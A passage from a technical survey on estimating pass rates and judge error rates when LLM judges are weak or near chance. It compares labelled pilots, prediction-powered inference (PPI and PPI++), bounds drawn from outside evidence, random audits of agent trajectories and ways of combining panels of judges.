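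Corrada-Emmanuel describes the alarm as having "no false positives". If the items have true labels and the search is complete, an alarm proves that at least one judge fails the requirement. The search includes answer keys under which the judges' errors are correlated, so shared errors cannot cause a false alarm. The alarm doesn't show which judge is at fault, and it doesn't go off when the judges agree on wrong answers.

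Corrada-Emmanuel's demonstration, however, does not hold up. It uses 25 comparisons between pairs of chatbot responses from MT-Bench, a public benchmark. The graders are GPT-4 and the benchmark's authors, and each verdict is "model A", "model B" or "tie". The program is supposed to show that no answer key puts both graders above 50% on all three labels. But a key with 5 answers of "model A", 16 of "model B" and 4 of "tie" fits the published counts and does so. Under that key, GPT-4 is correct on 100% of the "model A" answers, 62.5% of the "model B" answers and 100% of the ties, and the benchmark's authors are correct on 60%, 100% and 75%. Both graders did fail to score above 50% on all three labels when judged against human experts' votes, but the graders' verdicts alone don't prove this.

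An alarm with a 50% requirement is rarely useful for judges near chance. If it uses only each judge's total number of acceptances, as in the demonstration, it can sound only when two judges' acceptance rates differ by at least 50 percentage points. Comparing verdicts item by item makes the test stronger, but it still misses the weak judge in the panel above. If judge 1's verdicts were the answer key, judge 2 would be correct on about 74% of each kind of item and judge 3 on about 53%. All three would meet the requirement, so if the verdicts occur at their expected frequencies, the alarm stays silent however many items the judges mark.

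The alarm is more useful with a stricter accuracy requirement. Two judges who are each at least 90% accurate can disagree on at most 20% of items. Judges 1 and 2 disagree on 26%, so at least one of them must be below 90% accurate, regardless of how their errors are correlated.

### The checks in order

| Check | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Covariances | Some judge has no clearly correlated pair among the others | Shared errors, which can increase covariances; noise in the third moment |
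| Several starting points | Equal likelihoods with different estimates, apart from label swaps | A sharp peak caused by shared errors |
| Profile likelihood of the prevalence | A nearly flat curve over a wide range | A sharp peak caused by shared errors |
| Smallest eigenvalue | A value close to zero compared with the largest | Distant solutions that fit equally well; shared errors |
| Posterior compared with prior | Overlap above 35%, or estimates that change with the prior | Narrow posteriors caused by shared errors |
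| Simulation and test inversion | Scattered refits, or a very wide or broken interval | Shared errors, because the simulated verdicts have none |
| Tests of conditional independence | Poor fit to the verdict patterns, or subsets of judges that disagree | Any dependence that a three-judge model can fit; a shared preference that divides items into two classes; shared errors among weak judges in small samples |
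| Logical alarm | No possible answer key meets the requirement | Judges who agree on wrong answers; most judges near chance |

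## What a small labelled sample, bounds or a better judge can restore

When the judge is near chance, a few dozen gold labels can be more useful than millions of unlabeled verdicts. In the running example, 30% of the answers are right and the judge has J = 0.1. Estimating the prevalence with a standard error of 5 percentage points took about 25 million answers, each with three verdicts. Labeling 84 randomly chosen answers and counting the right ones gives the same precision without a judge.

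### Measuring J with a labeled pilot

Gold labels also make it possible to measure J directly. If a labeled sample contains m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, the standard error of J is

√(Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀)

When both error rates are around 50%, this is about 0.10 with 50 answers of each kind and 0.05 with 200 of each.

A pilot with 50 labelled positives and 50 labelled negatives is enough to tell a good judge from a weak one. If the judge is correct on 85% of each in the pilot, the estimated J is 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.84. If the estimated J is 0.10, the interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, which rules out a good judge, but the judge could still be worse than chance. With 200 of each, a true J of 0.1 is two standard errors from zero. A true J of 0.05 needs 800 of each to be that far from zero, and no pilot of any size can show that J is exactly zero.

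The rarer class determines how many answers need labels, because nobody knows which answers are right before labeling them. Finding 50 right answers takes about 167 labels if 30% of the answers are right, and about 2,500 if 2% are. The sample also has to be random. If an analyst labeled only answers that the judge had accepted, every judge would appear to have Se = 1 and Sp = 0.

Labeling a randomly chosen subset also reduces the number of verdicts needed per item. Zhang and Martinez prove that their beta-binomial model then needs two instead of five. The labeled right answers give Se and the intraclass correlation, and the labeled wrong answers give Sp. The result holds whatever the sign of J.

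### Why labels help with prevalence but not with single items

Zhang and Martinez tested how much labels help in nine of their settings, three with J near 0.16, three near 0.62 and three near 0.91. They revealed between 5% and 50% of the labels, refitted the model, and repeated this with five different draws. The table gives the average error in prevalence and the AUC for ranking the unlabeled items by how likely they are to be right.

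| Share labeled | J ≈ 0.16: prevalence error | J ≈ 0.16: AUC | J ≈ 0.91: prevalence error | J ≈ 0.91: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.286 | 0.650 | 0.019 | 0.967 |
| 5% | 0.030 | 0.517 | 0.014 | 0.971 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.594 | 0.017 | 0.967 |
| 50% | 0.010 | 0.648 | 0.008 | 0.960 |

For the weak judges, labeling 5% of the items removed most of the error in the prevalence estimate but made the ranking worse. Once the model had labels, it no longer assumed that J was positive, and with so few labels it sometimes got the sign wrong. Six of the 15 fits ranked the items in reverse order.

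The drop in prevalence error overstates the benefit of labelling, as Zhang and Martinez acknowledge. In these settings, 5% is only five to seven items, and a random sample that small would typically miss the prevalence by about 15 percentage points. They instead drew right and wrong answers in nearly the same proportions as in the full sample, which requires knowing the prevalence in advance.

Their smaller simulation, which used random labels, is a fairer test. At J = 0.20, labelling 50 of the 500 items reduced the root mean squared error in prevalence from 0.318 to 0.064. The 50 labels without the verdicts gave 0.065, so nearly all of the improvement came from the labels. At J = 0.75, adding the verdicts to the labels reduced the error from 0.068 to 0.037.

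Prevalence is a property of the whole set, so every random label is direct evidence about it. But a label on one answer is almost no evidence of whether another is right, so the judge's verdicts are still the only evidence about the unlabeled answers. Suppose we learn from the labels that the judge in the running example has error rates of exactly 45%. An acceptance then raises the probability that an unlabeled answer is right from 30% to 34%, and a rejection lowers it to 26%, however many more answers we label.

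Labels can help with single items when the judge is clearly worse than chance, because they show that its verdicts should be reversed. In the same simulation, labels raised the AUC from 0.27 to 0.72 at J = −0.30.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a small random labeled sample with a large set of unlabeled verdicts. It estimates the share of correct answers by taking the judge's acceptance rate on the unlabeled answers and subtracting the judge's average bias, measured on the labeled ones. For example, if the judge accepts 50% of the labeled answers but only 32% are correct, its bias is 18 percentage points. If it accepts 48% of the unlabeled answers, the estimate is 48 − 18 = 30%.

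The method is valid however bad the judge is, and it never divides by J. However, a weak judge still adds noise. Chen and colleagues analyze a refinement called PPI++, which gives the verdicts a weight λ:

estimate = share right among labeled + λ × (acceptance rate on unlabeled − acceptance rate on labeled)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. With m labeled and n unlabeled answers and an overall acceptance rate of μ, their formula for the best weight is equivalent to

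λ = [n/(n + m)] × π(1 − π)J / [μ(1 − μ)]

This weight is proportional to J. The verdicts help because they can reveal that the labeled sample happens to contain too many or too few right answers. The verdicts of a judge at chance carry no such information, so the best weight is zero and the estimate is the share of right answers among the labeled ones. Chen and colleagues show that, for accept-or-reject verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest large-sample variance possible in this design, so no other correction can use a judge at chance to give a more precise estimate in large samples.

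The table gives standard errors, in percentage points, calculated from their variance formulas for 100 random labels and an unlimited number of verdicts. Prevalence is set at 30%, and the judge's error rates are equal on right and wrong answers.

| Method | J = 0.1 | J = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| PPI | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction, with error rates from the same labels | 50 | 3.8 |

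The judge's verdicts make 100 labels as informative as about 250 when J = 0.8, but only as informative as 101 when J = 0.1. The Rogan–Gladen correction does much worse than ignoring the judge, because it divides by J. Its entry of 50 points is also too optimistic, since with only 100 labels the estimated J will often be close to zero or negative.

### Bounds from outside evidence

An analyst who cannot label the current items may still have evidence about the judge from elsewhere. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer's *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* uses such evidence to derive a range for the prevalence without assuming anything about how errors are correlated.

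Assuming only that the judge accepts right answers at least as often as wrong ones does not narrow the range at all, because a judge at chance satisfies that assumption. The analyst has to set minimum values for the judge's accuracy. If Se is at least a and Sp is at least b, then

max(0, (μ + b − 1)/b) ≤ π ≤ min(1, μ/a)

The upper limit holds because accepted right answers make up at least aπ of all answers, and that share cannot exceed the acceptance rate μ. The lower limit follows from the same reasoning applied to rejected wrong answers.

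These bounds are narrow for a good judge. With μ = 0.34 and both minimums at 0.9, the prevalence must be between 27% and 38%. For the judge in the running example, μ is 0.48 and both Se and Sp are 0.55. Even if the analyst knows that neither is below 0.55, the prevalence can be anywhere from 5% to 87%. If the minimums are instead the lower confidence limits from a pilot with 200 answers of each kind, they fall to about 0.48, and almost any prevalence is possible.

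Patterns of agreement can also provide bounds. In the earlier panel with one judge at chance, the two good judges both accepted 41% of items and both rejected 41%. If outside evidence shows that at least 90% of the jointly accepted items are right and at least 90% of the jointly rejected ones are wrong, the prevalence is between 37% and 63%, however the judges' errors are related. Checking 100 random items from each group and finding 96 correct verdicts in each would support those minimums. If the checked items came from the current data, though, the analyst could use their labels to estimate the prevalence directly and more precisely. The bounds are more useful when the labels come from an earlier batch and the analyst trusts only that the 90% minimums still hold.

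### Limits on the error rates inside a likelihood

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* also restricts the error rates, but returns a single estimate instead of a range. It fits the prevalence, Se and Sp to the labeled and unlabeled data together by maximum likelihood, while keeping Se and Sp within set intervals, by default 75% credible intervals from the labeled data. The restriction can bias the estimate, but is meant to reduce its variance by more. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all items alike, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. A version that fits separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

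Intervals calculated from the same labels add no information about the judge. If two intervals each have a 75% chance of containing the true rate, and they miss independently, at least one misses in about 44% of samples.

The restriction also has little effect near chance. With 50 labeled answers of each kind, the judge in the running example would have intervals of about 47% to 63% for its acceptance rate on right answers and 37% to 53% for its rate on wrong ones. Its overall acceptance rate, 48%, lies inside both, so any prevalence from 0% to 100% is possible. For a judge with 10% error rates and the same number of labels, the intervals would limit the prevalence to about 23% to 36%.

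Narrower limits from outside evidence would have more effect but would also be riskier. If the analyst fixed both error rates exactly, a large enough set of verdicts would outweigh the labels, and the estimate would approach the Rogan–Gladen correction. Any mistake in the fixed rates would then be divided by J.

### Random audits of agents

A judge's J can also vary within one evaluation. For example, a judge of AI agents may be reliable on short trajectories and near chance on long ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* derives conditions under which such a judge can still be used to measure an agent's success rate. It assumes that the judge's error rates depend only on observed features of the trajectory and whether the agent succeeded, not on which agent produced it. The success rate is then identifiable if, for every kind of trajectory the agent produces, the calibration data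 include both successes and failures and J is not zero. The method applies the Rogan–Gladen correction separately to each kind of trajectory and averages the results.

When some kinds of trajectory do not meet these conditions, the method gives a range for the agent's overall success rate. The success rate on those trajectories could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the range is as wide as their share of the agent's work. In one example, they make up 20% of the trajectories, and the range is 44.5% to 64.5%, which includes the true rate of 52.5%. Extrapolating from short trajectories gives 43.1%, which is outside the range.

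A kind of trajectory with J = 0.05 counts as informative under the theorem, but the correction then multiplies every error by 20. It is safer to treat kinds with a small J as uninformative too, although this widens the range.

The alternative is to audit a random sample of the agent's own trajectories by having experts label them. A model predicts the success of every trajectory, and the expert labels show how far off the predictions are on the audited ones. Dividing each audited error by the trajectory's probability of being audited makes it count about eight times in a 12% audit. The estimated success rate is then correct on average even if the judge and the predictions are bad, provided that the auditor knows the selection probabilities and the expert labels are right.

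The paper compared the two approaches in a simulation with 48 kinds of trajectory. The correction had an average error of 0.188 with 600 calibration labels and 0.077 with 4,800, largely because many kinds had too few labels. A 12% audit had an error of 0.018 to 0.020. The paper does not give the number of trajectories, so these results do not show that audits need fewer labels. If half of the trajectories succeed, labelling 400 to 500 randomly chosen ones would give a similar error without a judge.

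The paper also considers panels of three judges whose errors may be related. The analyst sets a limit on how far the observed covariances and third moment may differ from the values that independence would produce, then keeps every prevalence consistent with that limit. In one example, the true prevalence was 52.5%. Assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2%, and allowing for the simulated dependence gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. The limit has to come from outside the panel's verdicts. This approach fails for weak judges, because their covariances are so small. With three judges at J = 0.1 and a prevalence of 30%, the covariances are 0.0021, so a limit that allows error correlations of 0.01 rules out no prevalence.

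### Better judges, and more of them

If the goal is to classify individual items, the remaining option is a better judge. This can sometimes be the same model given more information, such as the answer key in Zhang and Martinez's study.

An analyst can test any number of candidate judges on the same labelled pilot sample, but the top-scoring judge's estimated J will be too high. Among 20 judges at chance, each tested on 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the highest estimated J would average about 0.19. The analyst can avoid this bias by choosing the judge on one half of the labels and measuring its J on the other.

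Taking a majority of repeated verdicts is not a reliable fix. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* points out that a majority vote moves each accuracy further from 50%, so an accuracy already below 50% gets worse. A judge that accepts 79% of wrong answers would accept 89% of them under a majority of three independent verdicts. Adding a different judge is better. A fourth informative judge with independent errors makes a panel's error rates identifiable even if one of the other three is at chance.

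Researchers disagree about what to do with the weak judges on a large panel. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues for keeping them and using labels to learn how much weight to give each vote. In theory, an extra judge cannot make the best possible combination of votes worse. Once its votes are reversed, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, and only a judge at exactly 50% contributes nothing.

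A weak judge contributes very little. In Li's error bound for judges with independent errors, about a hundred judges with J = 0.1 contribute as much as one with J = 0.8.

On four benchmarks, Li compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with the three, five or ten most accurate judges, using log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes. After calibration with labels, the full panel had the lower loss in 11 of 12 comparisons. On JudgeBench, for example, its loss was 0.016, compared with 0.019 for the top five.

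These losses are too low to be convincing. Every pair whose correct label gets a probability below 50% adds at least 0.69 to the total before averaging, so a loss of 0.016 means at most 2.3% of the pairs were misjudged. Before calibration, the same panel was wrong on 26% of them, and the top three judges on 20%. The calibration only adjusts a single combined score, so it should not remove nearly all of the errors. Perhaps almost all of the labels were the same, for instance because the better answer always came first in the data. The calibration could then reach a low loss without using the judges' output.

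Zhu and colleagues emphasize that every added judge requires more labels, especially with a full table of verdict patterns, which doubles in size with each one. They recommend setting some labels aside to choose the number of judges and the way to combine them.

The two positions are compatible if weak judges are combined in a weighted vote rather than a full table. Even then, there must be enough labels to learn whether each judge is better or worse than chance. With 50 labelled answers of each kind, a judge with J = 0.1 appears worse than chance in about 16% of samples, and the vote would then count its verdicts backwards.

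### An order of decisions

1. Label a random sample of the items in question and calculate J with its confidence interval, separately for each model or type of item that will be compared.
2. If the interval for J is well above zero, correct the acceptance rate, preferably with PPI++. For classifying single items, Zhang and Martinez found that results get much worse below a J of about 0.5 and are unreliable below 0.2.
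3. If J is small or its sign is uncertain and the goal is a pass rate, label more items and use the labels alone. About 100 random labels give a 95% interval of at most ±10 points, and about 385 give ±5. Anyone who plans to stop as soon as the result looks clear needs intervals designed for repeated checking. In simulations in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, ordinary 95% intervals checked after every trajectory contained the truth throughout in only 53.5% of runs.
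4. If more labels are not available but outside evidence supports minimum values for the judge's accuracy, report the resulting range, even if it is wide.
5. Otherwise, report no estimate of the pass rate. Publish the raw acceptance rate together with the interval for J, so that readers can see how little the verdicts reveal.
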